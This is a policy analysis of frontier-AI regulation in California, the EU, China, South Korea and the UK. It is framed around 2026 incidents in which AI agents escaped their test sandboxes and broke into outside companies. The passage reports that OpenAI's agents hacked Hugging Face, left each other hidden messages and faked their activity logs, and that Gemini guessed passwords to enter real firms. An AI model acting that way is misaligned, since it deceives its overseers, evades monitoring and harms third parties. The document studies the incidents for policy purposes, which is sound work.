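The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 was close to what legislators had in mind when they wrote about loss of control. But at a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local.

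Snow was clearly right about most of the definition. Nobody died or was injured, and there is no sign of damage anywhere near $1 billion. The law's exclusion for safety tests applies only to deception, and only in a test designed to provoke deception. OpenAI designed its test to measure how well the models could hack, so KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* goes too far in saying that the law expressly excludes this kind of test.

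The attack was arguably reportable as deception of the developer, because independent investigators found that the agents had left each other hidden messages and faked parts of their activity logs. The state would also have had to show that the deception demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk, which OpenAI could dispute. Snow spoke about two weeks before the investigators published their findings, so he may not have known about the faked logs, but the office did not change its position afterwards. A spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

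If that reading is correct, the law misses the most useful early warnings. The state could learn a lot about what a more capable model might do from an incident in which a model breaks into another company without hurting anyone. By the time 50 people have been injured, the state will probably have heard about the incident from someone else. Mission Local reports that SB 53 also didn't cover similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta.

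Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the attack. Even if it had, it might not have prevented the attack. An annual audit could have found weak monitoring, or it could have missed the previously unknown software flaw that the agents used to escape. Calvin claims only that the state could have started to set up compulsory audits. Instead, OpenAI chose to let investigators in and set the terms. The investigators looked at 18 days of activity and agreed not to examine how well the company had responded.

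The public can't yet tell how many other incidents companies have reported, because California keeps the reports confidential and the first anonymised summary isn't due until 1 January 2027. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the August hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, had warned that without a systematic way to check compliance, the state would have to depend on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents, although other staff have some protection under general California law.

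The strongest defence of SB 53 is that its drafters designed it as a first step. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) argue that the law can produce the evidence that later rules need. They write that legislating early may entrench bad rules, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. But this defence depends on the law actually collecting evidence, and the public learned of the July attack through the two companies involved. Singer and colleagues themselves conclude that California must make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

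In August, OpenAI also proposed amending SB 53 to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. It also wanted better protection against models getting around a company's internal controls, Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) presents this as a reversal by a company that had opposed SB 53, but Engadget dates OpenAI's opposition to 2024, when the bill was SB 1047. The proposed monitoring would be useful, but in the passages Engadget quotes, OpenAI does not ask for the compulsory audits that SB 1047 would have introduced.

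### California goes to court

California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September. He did not need a reportable incident to do so. *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) describes the subpoena as one step in a wider investigation of OpenAI's security incidents and the dangers its models pose. OpenAI said it looked forward to providing the information and had strengthened its safeguards since the attack, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

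On 16 November, Bonta sued OpenAI. The California Attorney General's Office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and of misleading the public about this. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the suit alleges public nuisance and unfair or fraudulent business practices. Both grounds are much older and broader than anything in SB 53, which expressly leaves other legal remedies intact.

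They also let Bonta ask for more. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the conduct he considers illegal. Either could cost a company of OpenAI's size far more than a $1 million penalty. But the state will have to persuade a court to apply general rules to a new kind of harm, which might be harder than proving that a company broke a clear promise in its published framework.

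This case also involves published promises, since Bonta argues that OpenAI's assurances about safety and security were deceptive. If he wins on that point, a company could face legal consequences for what it says in a voluntary document, even if no AI law requires the company to follow it. Companies might respond by keeping their promises more carefully or by making vaguer ones.

OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. It also pointed to the detailed reports it had published and the safeguards it had added. The first point has some support, because Anthropic's models had also broken into outside organisations during tests, but other companies' failures don't show that OpenAI's safeguards were adequate. The court had not ruled on the claims by early December.

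Newsom has moved closer to the bill he vetoed. In the autumn of 2026 he signed an executive order that calls for research into a "kill switch" for AI agents that escape control. On 18 November California published recommendations for new legislation, including safety and security standards, continuing oversight of developers and state powers to respond to emergencies, as Varona (2026) reports in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*. Standards set by the state would fill the largest gap in SB 53, but the legislature would have to pass them, and Congress could override them.

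## What have the European Union and other governments adopted?

California lets developers decide whether their safety frameworks have tiers. The European Union expects tiers under its code of practice, which most of the leading American developers have signed. But in Europe, too, companies decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, as they had agreed to do at a summit in Seoul.

### The promises made in Seoul

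Britain and South Korea hosted the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. On its first day, 16 companies agreed to the voluntary commitments in the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu AI. A few others, including Nvidia, joined later.

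Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*, the framework had to define when a severe risk would be "intolerable" unless adequately reduced. The companies also said they would not develop or deploy a system if they could not sufficiently reduce its risks, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. This is an if-then commitment with the strictest possible consequence, but each company set its own threshold, and nobody else could reject one that was too high to have any effect.

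In November 2025, Bengio and colleagues listed 12 companies that had published or announced a framework. Ten were among the original 16, and the other two, Magic and Nvidia, had joined after the summit. The remaining six of the original 16 were not listed: IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Some of them may still have published a framework, since Bengio and colleagues gave the total as "at least" 12.

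At the end of the summit, the UK government announced that 27 nations would also work on shared thresholds for severe risks, such as AI helping people build biological or chemical weapons. Shared thresholds would have limited the companies' freedom to set their own. But neither California's law nor the European code contains any, and Anterola and colleagues were still arguing for them in 2026.

### What the AI Act requires

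The EU's AI Act became law in 2024. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The Act defines systemic risk as large-scale harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, arising from the abilities of the most advanced models. A company can try to rebut the presumption, but Kodama and Chen note that the duties apply unless the AI Office grants a waiver. The AI Office supervises these models and is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive.

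Article 55 of the Act then gives the developer four duties:

- evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses
- assess and reduce systemic risks
- track serious incidents and report them
- protect the model and the equipment it runs on against intruders

These duties are broad. The Act doesn't specify how dangerous a model must be before its developer has to filter its answers, or how well the filter must work. A developer that ran a few weak tests and one that tested for months could both claim to have evaluated their models.

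The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, details how companies can comply with the AI Act. The European Commission describes it as a voluntary tool prepared by independent experts. Its chapters on transparency and copyright concern every provider of a general-purpose model. The chapter on safety and security, the part that resembles the companies' own frameworks, concerns only the few providers whose models pose systemic risk.

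### The Code, step by step

A company following the chapter by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* first writes a framework and gives the AI Office an unredacted copy. The framework has to explain how the company assesses risks, which risks it accepts and who is responsible. It also has to include an estimate of when the company will build a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. Companies can start from a template that METR (2025) based mainly on the Code and put into the public domain.

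The company then identifies the risks of the particular model. It must always consider the Code's four named risks and also look for others, for example by studying past incidents and the model's unusual features. This addresses a weakness that Stelling and colleagues found in most of the companies' frameworks. For each risk, the company works out how the harm could happen, tests the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be.

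The company then defines tiers, which must be measurable and refer to what the model can do, although it may add other measures, such as how the model tends to behave. Suppose a tier is the point at which biology graduates complete a hazardous planning task twice as often with the model as with a search engine. If tests show that they complete it 1.7 times as often, the model is below the tier, but perhaps not far enough below, because the Code also calls for a safety margin to allow for errors in the tests.

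The Code requires at least one tier above the model's present abilities. In September, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, the top level of its Preparedness Framework, so that framework has no higher tier. To follow the Code, OpenAI would need either a further tier in another document or a good reason to judge the risk without one, since the Code allows other criteria where tiers don't suit a risk.

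After that, the company decides whether the risk is acceptable. It may continue to develop, sell or use the model only if every systemic risk is acceptable once safeguards are in place. Otherwise it has to strengthen the safeguards, restrict the model or keep it off the market. How strict this requirement is depends on what the company considers acceptable. The requirement is close to the promise that Anthropic, which has signed the Code, dropped from its voluntary policy in February 2026.

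A signatory can amend its framework, even just before a release, as long as it explains the change and sends the new version to the AI Office. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, therefore slightly overstates the constraint when it says that defining the tiers in advance is critical because it stops companies from adjusting their tolerance just before a release. But a company that raised its tolerance the week before a launch would have to justify this to a regulator, which is more awkward than publishing a justification a month later, as California allows.

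The Code gives familiar examples of safeguards, including cleaning the training data, teaching the model to refuse, filtering requests and answers, and giving the model to a few users first. Each company also sets a security goal that names the attackers it intends to stop. Kodama and Chen point out that the goal has to cover at least outside attackers who don't work for a state, and insiders, including a model that tries to copy itself out. Two months before the Code came out, Anthropic had excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats its ASL-3 standard covers. The Code may require more than that standard, but it doesn't specify how skilled an insider the company has to stop.

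The results go into a model report, which the AI Office normally receives by the time the model goes on sale. In the report, the company must explain why it considers the risks acceptable and what would make that reasoning fail. A system card may contain much of the same evidence, but the company writes it for the public, chooses what to include and can leave out anything that would help an attacker or a competitor. The AI Office does not have to approve the report before release, so the Code is not a licensing system.

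### Outside evaluation and its exceptions

Signatories also have to let independent evaluators test each new model. According to Kodama and Chen, the evaluators should get adequate computing power, documentation and access to the model, possibly including a version with few safeguards. The Code recommends at least 20 business days of access before release. Legislators in California and New York dropped similar requirements.

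The company can skip the evaluators if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has been through the process, or if it looks for qualified evaluators and can't find any. The first exception sensibly spares minor updates. It should not cover a model that is clearly more capable than the last one, but the company makes that comparison itself. The second could become important because few organisations can test frontier models, and evaluators also need to be independent of the companies that give them access.

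A company must report a serious incident to the AI Office within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. It must report a serious breach even if nobody is hurt. California's emergency office decided that the Hugging Face attack did not meet its reporting threshold, but European officials did receive reports of such incidents. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, confirmed this in Lisbon in November, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

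She also said that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press because companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. A reporting duty can't help with incidents that the developer has missed.

### Four risks, and the gaps in the companies' own lists

The Code's four named risks are:

- **CBRN:** the model makes chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents easier or worse.
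- **Cyber offence:** it enables large, sophisticated attacks on computer systems.
- **Harmful manipulation:** it enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down the model.

None of the three American companies in the next table other than Google covers the whole list in the voluntary frameworks discussed earlier:

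| Risk | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, version 2 | Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | Meta, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Chemical and biological | Chemical and biological; the rest for research only | Covered | Chemical and biological |
| Cyber offence | No threshold | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Harmful manipulation | Absent | Removed in 2025 | Covered | Absent |
| Loss of control | Covered as misaligned AI | Partly, through AI self-improvement | Covered | Absent |

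Manipulation is the risk most often omitted, and understandably so, because it is hard to assess. Tests can show that people change their minds after talking to a model, but it is much harder to measure whether a model could distort a national election, or to separate harmful persuasion from ordinary argument. The Code doesn't solve these problems, but it doesn't let signatories cite them as a reason to omit manipulation.

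OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Code, so whatever their voluntary frameworks omit has to appear in the separate documents they keep for legal purposes.

### Who signed the Code

When the European Commission (2025) published its list of signatories in August 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI had signed all three chapters of the Code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it has to show by other means that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

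Meta must still comply with the law despite refusing to sign the Code. The Commission expects companies that haven't signed to explain how their own measures meet the Act's requirements, according to guidelines that Kodama and Chen quote. A company could do this with a gap analysis, a point-by-point comparison of its measures with those in the Code. A company without outside evaluators, for example, might argue that a separate internal team gives equally reliable results. The Commission would have to decide whether it agreed.

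Companies that don't sign the Code can also expect more scrutiny, because the AI Office will know less about how they work. The Code is voluntary, but officials use it as the standard for judging every company. A company therefore gains little by not signing unless it thinks it can persuade officials to accept less.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Signatories were expected to follow the Code from August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models for another year. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that, since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand technical documents, run its own evaluations, order corrective steps and issue fines. The office can also restrict access to a model, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

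The Commission sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August. He is a lawyer whose firm represents providers, so he probably saw the letters. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August and describes two sets of requests. One set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The other concerned safety, security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models already on sale. The Commission did not name the recipients, but Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models.

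These requests are an early step. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself, and the Commission can then order changes. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 September that, in extreme cases, the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that it had not previously mentioned a recall in connection with specific incidents.

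A week later, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test, partly by guessing passwords that it treated as within the rules of the exercise. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports this alongside the similar cases at OpenAI and Anthropic. On 9 October Virkkunen convened the scientific experts who advise the AI Office, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. By 12 October the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to explain the incidents, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026).

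The Commission sent both companies more questions on 6 November, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. This last question matters most for the future because both companies' safety arguments depend partly on monitoring.

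In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who said the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Four months after its powers took effect, the Commission had announced no fines or model restrictions over these incidents.

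### Does the Act cover a model that is still in testing?

All the incidents happened during tests, which may put them outside the law. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the Act, say current rules do not apply to research and testing. The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* reports that the Commission rejects that view. Regnier said the Act can apply from the testing phase if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market.

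According to a Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico, the Commission won't apply the rules to the test itself, but it will if the model escapes and affects the European market, as the official said had happened with Hugging Face. This is sensible, because a break-in does the same harm whether or not the model was on sale. But the text may not support it, because an exception for research would normally depend on what the developer was doing, and the developer was still doing research when the model escaped.

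The Commission could also argue that the incidents count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, according to people familiar with its plans who spoke to Bloomberg. The Code supports this argument because it asks signatories to assess risks throughout a model's life, including before release. A company would still reply that the Code only explains the law and can't extend it. The Commission's case would be much easier if one of the models involved was already on sale. No court has ruled on any of this, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treats the Act's reach as an open question.

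The EU also faces practical limits. The AI Office has about 125 staff, which Benifei thinks is nowhere near enough. The EU had to wait months to test Anthropic's Mythos after the US export controls, and an official admitted this could happen again. In an open letter described by Uuk, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell complain that the most demanding duties rest on what companies declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results. This is probably the right priority, because the Code requires companies to give the AI Office a great deal of information, and somebody has to be able to tell whether it is true.

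### Three hundred million dollars against one million

The maximum fine for a provider of a general-purpose model is 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of $10 billion, that is:

0.03 × $10 billion = $300 million

The maximum penalty under California's SB 53 is $1 million per violation. California would have to prove 300 violations to reach the European figure, or 1,500 for a company with a turnover of $50 billion.

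These figures make the EU look far stricter, but they are ceilings, and a company deciding whether to cut a corner also has to consider how likely a fine is and how large it would be in practice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the EU punishes 2% of breaches and typically imposes a tenth of the maximum, while California punishes 80% and imposes all of it:

EU: 0.02 × $30 million = $600,000

California: 0.8 × $1 million = $800,000

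On these assumptions, California's law would deter the company more. Nobody knows the real probabilities, because neither California nor the EU has yet publicly fined a company for breaking its rules on catastrophic or systemic risk.

California and the EU also penalize different failures. A company that promises very little has few commitments it could be penalized for breaking in California, but in the EU it could still be in breach for failing to adequately assess or reduce a risk. The EU duty is more demanding, but the Commission would have to show what adequate measures would have been, and the company could dispute this with its own experts.

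Fines may not be the most powerful penalty in either the European Union or California. An EU order to withdraw a model could cost a company all its European revenue from that model. California's lawsuit against OpenAI could also lead to costly orders, but under laws older than SB 53. Comparing how strict the two systems are would require comparing what companies do differently because of them, such as delaying a model or hiring outside testers.

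### China, South Korea and the United Kingdom

China's binding rules for generative AI depend mainly on who can use a service and what content it might produce. Since 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms if they offer the public a service that could influence opinion or mobilise people. This rule covers a chatbot with modest abilities and millions of users, but it may not cover a far more capable model that a company uses only internally.

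Official guidance comes closer to the Western frameworks. A national standards committee published an AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and a second version a year later. The second version discusses loss of control and help with weapons of mass destruction. It suggests grading risks by where people use a system, how widely they use it and how capable it is. The document is not binding, and it doesn't specify test results at which a developer should add a given safeguard or stop.

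In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies also signed voluntary safety commitments drawn up by an industry alliance. The commitments cover matters such as safety teams, testing and data security but do not set capability thresholds. The clearest Chinese example of a tiered safety framework is still the one from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and Concordia AI, which uses yellow and red lines. It applies to the laboratory and does not bind DeepSeek or Alibaba.

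South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It covers systems above a compute threshold that also meet conditions on how advanced and how risky they are. The government set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP, ten times the European figure. Developers of these systems must identify, assess and reduce risks over the system's whole life and be ready to respond to accidents. Separate duties cover "high-impact" uses in areas such as health care and hiring. The law does not define levels of dangerous abilities or require particular safeguards at each level. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. A frontier developer would suffer far more from the damage to its reputation than from the fine.

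The United Kingdom has no law on frontier models, even though it co-hosted the Seoul summit and asked developers for capability thresholds as early as 2023. In July 2024 its new government said it would seek to place requirements on companies developing the most powerful models, but it had not introduced a bill by the autumn of 2026. The government's AI Security Institute measures models' capabilities, but companies have no legal duty to act on its results.

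The institute depends on companies' cooperation, which it has often received so far. It published its evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, the month Anthropic announced the model. The EU, which has the legal power to demand access to such models, waited months longer.
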